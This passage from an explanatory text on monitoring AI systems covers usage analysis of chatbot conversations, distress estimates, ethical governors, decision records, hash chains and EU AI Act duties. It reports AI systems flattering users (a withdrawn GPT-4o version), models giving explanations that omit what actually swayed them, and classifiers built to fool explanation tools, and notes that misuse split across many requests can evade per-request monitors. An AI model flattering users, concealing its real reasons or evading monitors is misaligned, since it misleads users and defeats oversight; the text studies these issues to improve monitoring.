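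People learn to enjoy chess or opera through exposure, so their starting tastes are not always the right standard. The bottom row of the table instead uses what people would have come to like anyway. A real service could approximate this by giving 1% of its viewers random recommendations and comparing their tastes with everyone else's after a year. The comparison would miss part of the effect on society, because viewers in the 1% would still talk to friends whose tastes have changed and watch clips that producers made to suit those tastes.

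### Finding patterns in millions of conversations

A chatbot's developer has access to users' conversations, but its staff can't read millions of them, and users would object if they tried. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations without anyone reading the originals.

1. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what its topic is, and leaves out private details.
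2. Software groups similar answers and discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. A model reads the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
5. Staff browse the groups, from broad categories down to narrow ones.

On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio identified the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. Anthropic used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts writing spam for search engines. Staff could not have seen this pattern in any one conversation.

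Clio's privacy rules also hide some harms. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a dozen people with a rare illness, Clio may discard the group as too small. The published results leave out business customers, so they would not cover a lender whose pay-slip agent runs on Claude.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for a slow kind of harm they call disempowerment. A conversation disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, replaces their own value judgements, or leads them to act against their values. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

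According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 in 1,300 conversations with Claude had severe potential for distorting beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorting value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 for distorting actions. The rates depended strongly on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three, compared with under 1% of those about software development. In one common pattern, users asked Claude for the exact words to send to a romantic interest, sent them, and came back for the next message.

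These figures measure the potential for harm. Signs that someone had acted on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, but Sharma and colleagues regard their figures for actual harm as a lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never return to mention it. The ratings are also fairly coarse. More than 95% came within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so "moderate" counts as agreeing with "severe". The screening model also wrongly screened out about a tenth of the conversations that mattered.

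Anthropic has allowed some outside scrutiny through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026, it let three research groups design their own studies, each on about 250,000 conversations. A Stanford group found that over half of the conversations it studied involved people delegating consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

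The outside researchers received only categories and percentages, so if a badly worded question sorts conversations into the wrong category, nobody can read a few of them to check. The researchers practised on public conversations, which they could read, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic. A developer could reduce this risk by asking some users for permission to read their conversations and having people check whether the categories fit.

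### Estimating how many users are in distress

Usage analysis looks for patterns in conversations, but measuring wellbeing requires counting people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a typical week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, though some are in more than one group.

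Small errors have a large effect on rates this low. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector finds 80% of them but also flags 0.05% of everybody else. It then flags 0.056% + 0.05% = 0.106% of users, and nearly half of those flags are wrong. If engineers later cut the false-positive rate to 0.02%, the estimate falls to 0.076%. The company could then report a 28% drop in distress even though no user's condition had improved. OpenAI warns that its later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. An operator that wants to track a trend should run the old detector alongside the new one for a while, and have clinicians check a sample of users whom neither detector flagged.

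Clinicians' judgments aren't a fully reliable standard either. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's replies to people in distress were desirable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If half the replies were desirable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time. The clinicians still judged that, in difficult conversations, an updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than the older GPT-4o.

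Better replies to single messages may not do much to prevent harm that builds up over a conversation. In tests that Anthropic reported in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of longer conversations. Anthropic also runs a classifier that checks live conversations for such risks and shows the user a banner with helplines, though this suits a crisis within one conversation better than a dependence that grows over months.

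To detect dependence, an operator would have to follow the same person over time and look for changes such as longer daily use or fewer mentions of friends. That means keeping an intimate record of vulnerable people. A reasonable compromise is to recruit volunteers who agree to such a record and to a wellbeing questionnaire every few months. Volunteers won't be typical of all users, but the operator can use their answers to check whether these changes correspond to changes in wellbeing.

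### Complaints, and harms that users enjoy

In March 2025, OpenAI's leaders began receiving strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died.

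Complaints can reveal a kind of harm that nobody thought to list, and they are one of the few instruments open to people who don't use the system, such as the partner in the first example. They can't show how common a harm is, because nobody knows how many affected people stayed silent. An operator should give non-users a way to complain, record each complaint with the model version and the type of harm, and look for clusters. (Some serious incidents also bring a legal duty to report.)

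People rarely complain about harms they enjoy. In April 2025, OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-4o on some users, who preferred its replies and were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it flattered people too much, but the company released it anyway. After widespread mockery, OpenAI decided within days to withdraw it. Engineers found that training had put too much weight on replies that users liked. Sharma and colleagues found a similar preference among Claude's users, who gave above-average approval to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's words or moral judgements, but not when they had acted on a false belief.

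A monitor that relies on users' reactions will find some harms and miss others. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has models look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, and then work out what went wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet program that would delete some data, and the program deleted whole rows without making a backup. The method can find failures that nobody had predicted, but it is much less likely to find flattery, because the user's mood may improve until the harm occurs.

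### Repeating an impact assessment

An impact assessment describes who a system could harm, how badly, and what the operator will do about it. Canada's federal government requires its departments to complete one for automated decision systems. Their answers to a questionnaire place the system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels require stricter safeguards. Departments must update the assessment when the system's function or scope changes.

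The lender could repeat its assessment every year and whenever it enters a new region. A second assessment can do more than the first because real people will have received loans or refusals by then. It can also supply the comparison group that the loan records lack. Suppose the model approves anyone who scores 600 or more. People who score 600 to 605 are very similar to people who score 594 to 599, except that they received a loan. If 30% of the approved people and 22% of the declined people fall behind on rent in the following year, the loans probably did harm to people near the cutoff. With 1,000 people in each group, the 8-point difference has a margin of error of about 4 points. The result doesn't show how loans affect people who score 750, and people who refuse to answer the survey could distort it.

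An assessment has no effect if nobody has to act on it. After the study of heavy ChatGPT users, safety researchers suggested reminding people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and that nobody took up the idea again until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. Those doubts may have been fair, but a break reminder would do little harm even if the study turned out to be wrong.

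### Checking an action against encoded rules

Ethical rules that apply to single actions are easier to monitor than effects on society. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, designed an "ethical governor" for armed military robots. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon, and enforces the rules there.

1. The control software proposes to fire at a target.
2. The governor gathers the available information about the target and its surroundings.
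3. It compares the proposal with encoded prohibitions from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. Breaking a single prohibition blocks the attack.
4. It looks for an encoded obligation, such as a mission order, that requires the attack. If there is none, the robot may not fire.
5. It estimates the damage to civilians and property for different weapons and firing positions, and looks for a combination that keeps the damage acceptable. If there is none, it blocks the attack.

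Arkin and colleagues tested the governor in simulation. In one scenario, based on a real event in Afghanistan, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because the rules protected such sites. The simulation showed that the software applied its rules correctly to the facts it received, but it did not test whether a drone could tell fighters from mourners, which is the harder problem on a battlefield.

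The design also relies on a safe default. A robot that holds its fire usually does less harm than one that fires by mistake, but the lender has no such default because refusing loans also does harm.

### Simulating the consequences

Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory took another approach in 2014, using a robot with few rules about actions. Before each move, it simulated the possible moves and what would probably follow, and scored each outcome. The robot was a small wheeled machine in an arena with an area marked as a hole, and other robots stood in for people about to fall in. An outcome in which a "person" fell in scored worse than one in which the robot had to go out of its way.

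When only one person was at risk, the robot headed them off. When two people approached the hole at once, it failed to save either in 14 of 33 runs, often because it kept switching between them until it was too late. It might have helped to have the robot keep its first choice unless the other became clearly better, much as a release condition stops a simplex system from switching too often.

Simulation can cover situations that no rule mentions, but only if the simulator predicts them well. The arena held a few robots that moved in simple ways. A lender could simulate a household's budget after a rise in interest rates, but would find it much harder to simulate a divorce or a second loan's effect on someone's health. The scoring matters as much as the simulation. In 2018, Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield showed that small changes could turn an ethical robot of this kind into a competitive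 or aggressive one, so an operator must protect the scoring rules as carefully as a monitor's limits.

### From a value to a check

Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019), in *Governance by Glass-Box*, propose a way to turn a value such as fairness into rules that a governor could apply. People first agree what the value means in a particular setting (the paper's example is a bank that grants mortgages), then write norms that express it, and then turn the norms into checks on the system's inputs and outputs. The checks don't examine the model's workings, so they apply equally to a neural network and a list of rules.

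1. *Value:* the bank should be fair.
2. *Interpretation:* one part of fairness is that customers who can afford a mortgage should get one.
3. *Norm:* a mortgage is affordable if the payments are less than 30% of the customer's expected income.
4. *Check:* whenever the payments are below 30%, the system's output must be an approval.

Suppose a couple earns $4,000 a month and asks for a mortgage that costs $1,100 a month, or 27.5% of their income. If the system declines them, the monitor raises an alarm. At $1,300 a month, or 32.5%, the bank may decide either way, because the norm only forbids refusing mortgages that cost less than 30% of the applicants' income.

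This value can conflict with privacy. To protect privacy, the bank might accept only the information that customers already give to the tax agency. Suppose the couple is expecting a baby and plans to work part-time, which will cut their income to $3,000. The payments will then take up about 37% of it. But the bank isn't allowed to ask about their plans, so its rules require it to approve a mortgage that they may struggle to pay. Aler Tubella and colleagues see an advantage in letting anyone read the norms and object to them, though they don't argue that these norms are the best ones.

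Fairness between customers is harder to turn into a check. One norm in the paper requires the same decision for people in the same five-year age bracket whose incomes differ by no more than $100 a month and whose loans differ by no more than $5,000. Someone who earns $2,000 must then get the same decision as someone who earns $2,100, who must get the same decision as someone who earns $2,200, and so on. With enough applicants to complete the chain, the bank has to approve everyone in the age bracket or nobody. Fixed income bands would avoid this, but people just either side of a boundary would get different decisions. The bank would do better to let the norm fail for a small share of similar pairs, as an awareness requirement allows, and have a person review those pairs.

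The 2019 paper leaves implementation to later work, so it offers no evidence about how often such checks would catch real breaches. But the worked example shows that writing a norm precisely can expose a fault in it before the system makes any decisions.

### Disagreement and missing cases

People disagree about values, and whoever writes the norms can favour their own side. For example, if a bank defines expected income as income over the next ten years, it favours people with permanent jobs over people on short contracts. A bank without written norms still favours some people, but its customers are less likely to find out whom. A monitor can check the same decisions against several interpretations of fairness and report where the results differ, so that people can debate specific disagreements.

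Autili and colleagues describe a project that goes further by giving each person a "software exoskeleton", a layer that blocks or adapts digital interactions according to that person's ethical and privacy preferences. This suits choices that mainly affect the user, such as who may see their data, but it can't settle a conflict between two people with different preferences. Most of the harms in this section involve more than one person.

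Any set of rules will also miss cases. Aler Tubella and colleagues give the example of a rule that caps mortgage interest at 1.5 times the central bank's rate. When that rate is 4%, the cap is 6%. When it falls to zero, the bank has to lend without interest. Arkin handles missing cases by forbidding any attack that no rule requires, and a lender could similarly send unusual applications to a person. That works only if the software recognises that a case is unusual. Here, it would keep applying the interest rule when the central bank's rate is zero. Whoever writes the rule could prevent this by also monitoring the assumption behind it, for example that the central bank's rate is between 1% and 8%.

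### Who measures the harm and who answers for it

A company that measures its own effect on society has reasons not to measure it too thoroughly. In October 2025, the month OpenAI published its estimates of users in distress, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year. An employee, rather than the company, made OpenAI's figures on life advice public.

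Companies sometimes publish results that reflect badly on them. Anthropic reported that its users prefer conversations with more potential for disempowerment, and that such conversations had become more common in its feedback data, though it could not say why. Publishing this is some evidence of good faith, but outsiders can't tell how many other findings the company has not published.

Independent testing can reveal some harms. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas. Such testers write their own conversations, so they can show that a chatbot fails but not how often it fails in ordinary use. Anthropic's pilot let outsiders study real use and gave them a contractual right to publish inconvenient findings. But Anthropic chose the partners, ran the tool and reviewed the results for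 privacy and accuracy before release. An auditor who could draw the sample and write the questions without the company's approval would provide stronger evidence.

People remain responsible for what the software does, whatever it checks. Arkin's wider design therefore requires a human operator to accept responsibility before a mission and again when overriding the governor. In an office, staff may stop using their own judgement because a decision has passed its checks, and each person can blame the monitor if something goes wrong.

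Naming an owner for each rule prevents some of this, as long as the owner has the power to change the outcome. If the 30% rule leads the bank to approve a mortgage that a couple can't afford, the executive who signed off the rule should answer for it, not the engineer who coded it correctly or a loan officer who couldn't overrule it.

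## Keeping records and meeting legal duties to monitor

In June, a woman in group B writes to the lender about a loan it refused her in March. The refusal letter gave a short credit history as the reason, but she has had credit for six years. Nobody at the lender remembers the application, so staff can answer her only from what the software stored in March.

A useful record of a decision holds the input that the model received, its output, the model version, the monitor's verdict, whatever a person did, and the time of each step. Hers might look like this:

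| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Income €2,400 a month; loan €9,000; credit history 14 months, from import program version 31 |
| Output | Score 571, cut-off 600, decline |
| Model version | 4.2 |
| Monitor verdict | Approval gap above 10 points; send declines with short histories to a reviewer |
| Human action | Reviewer 12 confirmed the decline after 40 seconds without opening the credit bureau's file |
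| Time | Decision 9 March, 10:02; review 11 March, 15:20; letter 12 March, 09:00 |

Staff run version 4.2 on the stored input and get 571 again, so the record accounts for the decision. When they change her credit history to 72 months, the score rises to 634, enough for a loan. The credit bureau confirms that her history goes back six years. Version 31 of the import program had copied only her newest account. Staff search for other declines with the same fault and find 130 more applications to reopen. The monitor had correctly sent her case to a person, but that person had barely looked at it.

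If any field were missing, part of this account would be too.

| Missing field | What the lender can no longer establish |
|---|---|
| Input | Which credit history the model received. If someone has since corrected the database, a rerun gives 634 and the decline looks inexplicable |
| Output | Whether the model declined her or a person overruled an approval |
| Model version | Whether a different score today comes from the data or from a newer model |
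| Monitor verdict | Whether anybody had a warning at the time |
| Human action | Whether a person took part in the decision, which can affect her legal rights |
| Time | Whether the review came before the letter, and when any legal deadline began |

The appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* guide adds changes that users make and breaches of performance targets, and recommends defining who may read the logs.

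The pay-slip agent needs a longer record, because a language model may give a different answer when staff rerun it. The lender has to store the agent's original output, its full instructions, the documents it read and every command it sent to other software. Without these, staff who rerun a disputed pay slip may not see the original mistake.

### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield, whose robot simulated the consequences of its moves, made a broader proposal with the computer scientist Marina Jirotka in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). They argued that robots and other autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. The recorder would continuously store what the machine sensed and relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why the machine caused an accident.

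The comparison with aviation depends on investigators as much as on flight recorders. After a crash, an independent body reads the data and publishes what it finds. But most people a lender wrongly declines just go elsewhere, so nobody examines their records.

The lender can make up for this by checking a random sample of records. Suppose all 131 faulty declines fell in one month, among 3,640 declines in total. If staff pick 50 of that month's declines at random and compare each stored input with the credit bureau's file, they have about an 84% chance of finding at least one faulty one, without waiting for a complaint.

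### Making changes to the log visible

An employee who wanted to hide the 40-second review could edit the record to say 14 minutes. Engineers can make such edits detectable with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to build different data with the same one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the new record and the previous fingerprint:

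*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ*₋₁ ‖ *rᵢ*).

Here *rᵢ* is the *i*th record, H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". If someone alters record 5,000 in a log of 8,000, fingerprint 5,000 no longer matches. Correcting it creates a mismatch at fingerprint 5,001, and each further correction moves the mismatch to the next fingerprint until the end of the log.

But a computer can recompute those 3,001 fingerprints in well under a second, so the chain alone does not protect against someone who controls the whole log. The lender therefore has to send the latest fingerprint somewhere its own staff cannot change it, for example to its auditor every night. Anyone can then check the log against the auditor's copy. An edit made before the nightly message would still go unnoticed, so a lender worried about this should send fingerprints more often.

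A related structure, the Merkle tree, combines fingerprints in pairs, then pairs of pairs, until one remains. If there are 8,000 records, the woman's lawyer needs only her record and 13 other fingerprints to confirm that it is in the log the auditor's copy covers. The lawyer doesn't need to see anyone else's application.

Neither structure makes a record true. The chain would have faithfully preserved the wrong credit history, and it can't reveal a decision that the software never logged. (Comparing the number of records with the number of letters sent can.)

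### When the stored reason is not the cause

The woman's letter correctly attributed the model's low score to a short history, but that history was false. In other cases, the stored reason is also wrong about the model.

Some credit models add up points for each answer, so the lender can read the reasons for a decision from the points. With a complex model, a second program has to estimate which inputs mattered, often by altering them slightly and recording how the output changes. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer can fool two popular programs of this kind. Their classifiers recognised the altered inputs and judged them by something harmless, while judging real people by a trait such as race or sex, so the explanations often named the harmless factor. An honest lender has a milder version of the problem, because if income and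 credit history rise and fall together, the program may attribute the effect of one to the other.

A language model's explanation is just more text from the same model. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are old, but in Golchin and Wetter's tests, newer ones also failed to report hints that had swayed them.

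The lender can test a stored reason if it has kept the input and the model version. Suppose a letter gives a short credit history as the reason for a refusal, and staff lengthen the history and rerun the model. If the score rises only to 588, the applicant would still have been declined, so the stated reason was not enough to explain the result. The accuracy of the reason also matters legally. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, so an explanation that is merely plausible would not meet the requirement.

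### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's main monitoring duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that judge whether people are creditworthy. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system or has it developed under its own name, from the *deployer*, who uses it. A lender that built its own model is both. The dates below are for a new credit model.

| Duty | What the Act requires | Who | From |
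|---|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Retention (Articles 19 and 26) | Keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | Both | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Design the system so that people can oversee it; assign competent people with authority to do so | Both | 2 December 2027 |
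| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance in use, under a written plan | Provider | In effect, 2 December 2027 |
| Incident reporting (Article 73) | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Mainly the provider | In effect, 2 December 2027 |
| Sensitive data (Article 4a) | Permits the use of such data to find and correct bias, on strict conditions | Both | 27 July 2026 |

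**Logging.** According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs are for spotting risks and substantial modifications, supporting post-market monitoring, and letting deployers monitor the system. The text lists specific fields only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. Those systems must record, among other things, the start and end of each use and who verified the results. A lender has to work out its own fields. The article does not require a log that reveals tampering.

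**Retention.** Article 19, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Lenders that fall under EU financial services law keep these logs as part of the records that law already requires. Six months would be too short for this lender, because its societal requirement tracks whether new borrowers miss a payment in their first six months, and the software would delete the log of each decision just as the outcome became known.

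**Human oversight.** Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says that many teams point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. It suggests showing a named reviewer, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, where a case goes next, and a record of what happened. Reviewer 12 would satisfy most of that list, and only the 40 seconds in the log show that the oversight failed.

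Deployers must monitor a system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. But Article 26 treats financial institutions as having met the monitoring duty if they follow the internal governance rules in financial services law. A bank could therefore comply without computing an approval gap, unless those rules or its duties as a provider require it to.

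### Reporting a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by a lender would fall into the last category, but a 14-point approval gap might not, because the gap alone doesn't show that the lender broke the law.

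The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the deadlines for reporting an incident, counted from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of it. The deadline is usually 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which can include a breach that harms people across several EU countries. The first report may be incomplete.

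It is hard to say when a lender becomes aware of a harm that builds up over thousands of decisions. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm on 3 March, the head of credit risk confirms the gap on 10 March, and the lawyers conclude on 20 March that it is discriminatory. The 15-day deadline could then fall on 18 March, 25 March or 4 April. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* also criticises the Act as vague about how serious an incident has to be. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. Its *AI Act* (2025) announcement presented a draft that September, and Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still described it as a draft after the law changed in July 2026. The lender should log all three dates and plan for the earliest deadline.

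Article 73 also requires a provider investigating an incident to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. A monitor that automatically retrains the model and overwrites the old one could destroy the evidence. Before any repair, the software should save a copy of the model, the monitor's code and limits, and the data they were using. The lender can then stop harmful decisions immediately and still show investigators what went wrong.

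### What applies in December 2026

Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them less than a month beforehand. The rules for listed uses such as lending now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The European Commission expects the main milestones to be complete by then, according to its *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

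On the most natural reading, no lender has to report under Article 73 yet. The rules that decide which systems are high-risk begin only in December 2027, and the amended Article 111 exempts high-risk systems already in use before then, unless their design later changes significantly. The timing is confusing because Articles 72 and 73 sit in a different chapter from those rules, which the Omnibus did not postpone. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page accordingly gives 2 August 2026 as the start of incident reporting.

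The exemption means that a model launched on 1 December 2027 could stay outside these rules for years, while a model of the same type first launched two days later would fall under them. (Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.) The exemption also gives lenders a reason not to fix their models, because the Omnibus does not say whether retraining on data from a new region counts as a significant design change. A lender that fears it does may prefer to leave a 14-point gap uncorrected.

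The Omnibus also made the template for the monitoring plan voluntary. The original Act required the Commission to set a binding one. The Commission must now publish guidance that includes the voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before lenders need it. Providers can fit their plans to their own systems, but the plans will be harder to compare.

Lawmakers gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. European standards bodies are writing "harmonised standards" that turn the Act's general wording into procedures. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement, but only after the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. A draft on quality management went out for public comment in October 2025, and in July 2026 the Omnibus still described the standards as delayed. The Act doesn't set a maximum approval gap,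 a sample size or a false-alarm rate, so for now each provider has to choose and defend its own.

A few duties already apply. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to track and report serious incidents since August 2025. On 2 December 2026, a ban took effect on AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It covers systems built to produce such material, and systems that foreseeably produce it and lack adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report. The Omnibus mentions filters during use and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. Many image generators therefore probably already need some form of monitoring to stay on the EU market.

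### Sensitive data and the approval gap

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives special protection to data such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Article 4a of the AI Act allows providers and deployers to process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Earlier wording covered only providers of high-risk systems. The National Law Review describes an opinion in which the EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping the "strictly necessary" test, and the final text keeps it. Sex and age are not specially protected, so a lender that monitors only sex and age needs an ordinary legal basis rather than Article 4a.

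The lender can use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict and document access, use measures such as pseudonyms, and record why it needed the data. Two further conditions are hard to reconcile with continuous monitoring.

No other party may receive or access the data. This appears to prevent the lender, if it relies on Article 4a, from sending applicants' answers to an outside body that returns only totals.

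The lender must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. With continuous monitoring, correcting bias is never finished, because the mix of applicants can change again next month. The lender could compute each month's totals (for example, 4,000 applicants from group B, 1,900 approved), delete the individual answers, and still follow the gap for years. But it couldn't use those totals to work out the results for older women in group B, or to correct a labelling error it discovers later. It should therefore decide which subgroups to count before it deletes anything, and avoid publishing totals so small that they identify people.

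### Cars and medical devices

In two industries, regulators already examine monitoring before a product can go on sale.

UN Regulation 157, from 2020, covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane without the driver steering. Countries that apply it approve a type of car only if its lane-keeping system checks itself for failures and confirms its own performance. For example, after starting, the car may have to show that it has detected an object at least as far away as its declared detection range. This is a better test than a heartbeat signal because it checks that the sensor can detect objects.

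The car must also record each time the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre, with the time and the software version. A note to the regulation suggests room for 2,500 entries, or about six months of use. The record shows whether the driver or the software was in control, but not why the software braked, so it is much narrower than Winfield and Jirotka's black box. UN Regulation 160 requires a separate recorder for crash data, such as speed and braking in the last seconds before an impact. Regulation 171, on driver-assistance systems, also requires manufacturers to monitor cars in use and report to the authorities. Drafts of a wider UN regulation on automated driving add requirements for a safety management system and a safety case.

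US medical device regulation addresses the different problem of how to let a model change after approval. Normally, a significant change needs a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. FDA guidance asks for the plan to include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

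For example, the maker of a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans might expect hospitals to buy new scanners. The plan could allow retraining on the new scans as long as the program still finds 90% of strokes in a fixed test set and flags no more healthy patients than before. The maker monitors the program to learn when to retrain it and whether the update worked. If the new version finds only 87% of strokes, the maker can't release it under the plan. The guidance is not binding, but the statute lets the FDA require performance standards for the changes and notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

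Lending would benefit from a similar arrangement, in which the lender describes in advance how it will retrain the model if the approval gap passes 10 points and which tests the new version must pass. Under the AI Act, when a system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as a substantial modification. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to leave old models unchanged by making clear that a planned fairness repair doesn't end the exemption for existing systems.

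### Voluntary standards

A lender can also follow standards that no general law requires, though a customer may insist on them in a contract.

- *ISO/IEC 42001* (voluntary) sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. The organisation decides what to monitor, how and when, keeps the results, and audits itself. Its list of controls includes event logs and monitoring in operation. An outside body can certify the organisation, but the certificate shows that it has a process, not that its approval gap is small.
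- *IEEE 7001* (voluntary) defines levels of transparency that an assessor can test, separately for groups such as users, the public and accident investigators. Winfield helped to write it, and its higher levels for investigators involve recording what the system did.
- *NIST's AI Risk Management Framework* (voluntary) recommends a plan for monitoring after deployment that covers feedback from users, appeals, overrides, incident response and retirement. NIST's 2026 report on monitoring, by Rao and colleagues, describes unsolved problems and sets no requirements.

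*capAI*, a voluntary audit procedure from 2022, usefully divides records by audience into a confidential internal review, a summary for a public database and an optional scorecard for customers. The internal review can still serve as evidence in a legal dispute, much as company accounts do. However, the procedure follows an early draft of the AI Act.

### When privacy rules limit what a monitor can use

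Every field in the woman's record helps to answer her complaint but could also leak. The GDPR bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, from the German blog datenschutz notizen, treats the AI Act's six months as a baseline for retention schedules, but that doesn't establish how much longer a lender may keep a record.

One answer is to delete records in stages. The lender could keep the full record for as long as the applicant can still complain. It could then remove the name and exact figures but keep the model version, the broad category of credit history and the repayment outcome, although nobody could then reconstruct an individual decision. Finally, it could keep only monthly totals, but then nobody could test a new explanation for an old gap.

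Deletion must also leave the hash chain intact, since the chain is supposed to reveal missing records. Engineers can store each record separately with a long random number and put only the fingerprint of the two in the chain. The chain then still works after the lender deletes the record and the number. Without the random number, someone could guess likely records, such as "income €2,400, declined", and check whether the fingerprint matched. The log should note each deletion and the rule that required it, so an investigator can tell a scheduled deletion from a suspicious one. Lawyers may still argue about whether the remaining fingerprint counts as personal data.

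Language models also complicate record-keeping because the company that runs the model is often not the company whose data it processes. The lender might use the pay-slip agent under a zero-retention contract, in which the model's developer agrees not to store the text of requests or answers. The developer can still check each request while the model is processing it, but can't review several requests together later. It may therefore miss someone who asks for a harmful program in 12 pieces that each look innocent.

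If the contract allows it, the developer could keep the alarms without the text, but then it couldn't tell false alarms from pieces of an attack. If the monitor has a false-positive rate of 1%, an account that makes 3,000 harmless requests in a day will set off about 30 false alarms on average.

Another design runs the monitor where the customer already keeps the text. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Anthropic opened a public test of such a service in November 2026 for customers with zero-retention contracts. The service helps them spot misuse of Claude spread over many requests, while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

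This suits a lender that wants to catch a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen password. It is much weaker when the customer is responsible for the misuse, because the customer controls the evidence. A hash chain could help here too. If the customer sent the developer a fingerprint of its log every hour, an investigator could later tell whether the customer had altered the conversations, without the developer having to hold them. The customer could still delete the whole log or refuse to hand it over, so the contract would need a remedy, such as allowing the developer to suspend the account.

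## Testing the monitor and setting its alarm level

Three figures describe how well a monitor works. Recall is the share of real cases that it flags, the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. Engineers can measure recall and the false-positive rate on prepared cases before launch. Precision also depends on how common the harm is in live use. When the harm is rare, nearly all the alarms staff receive can be false, even if the monitor had excellent test results.

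### The test procedure

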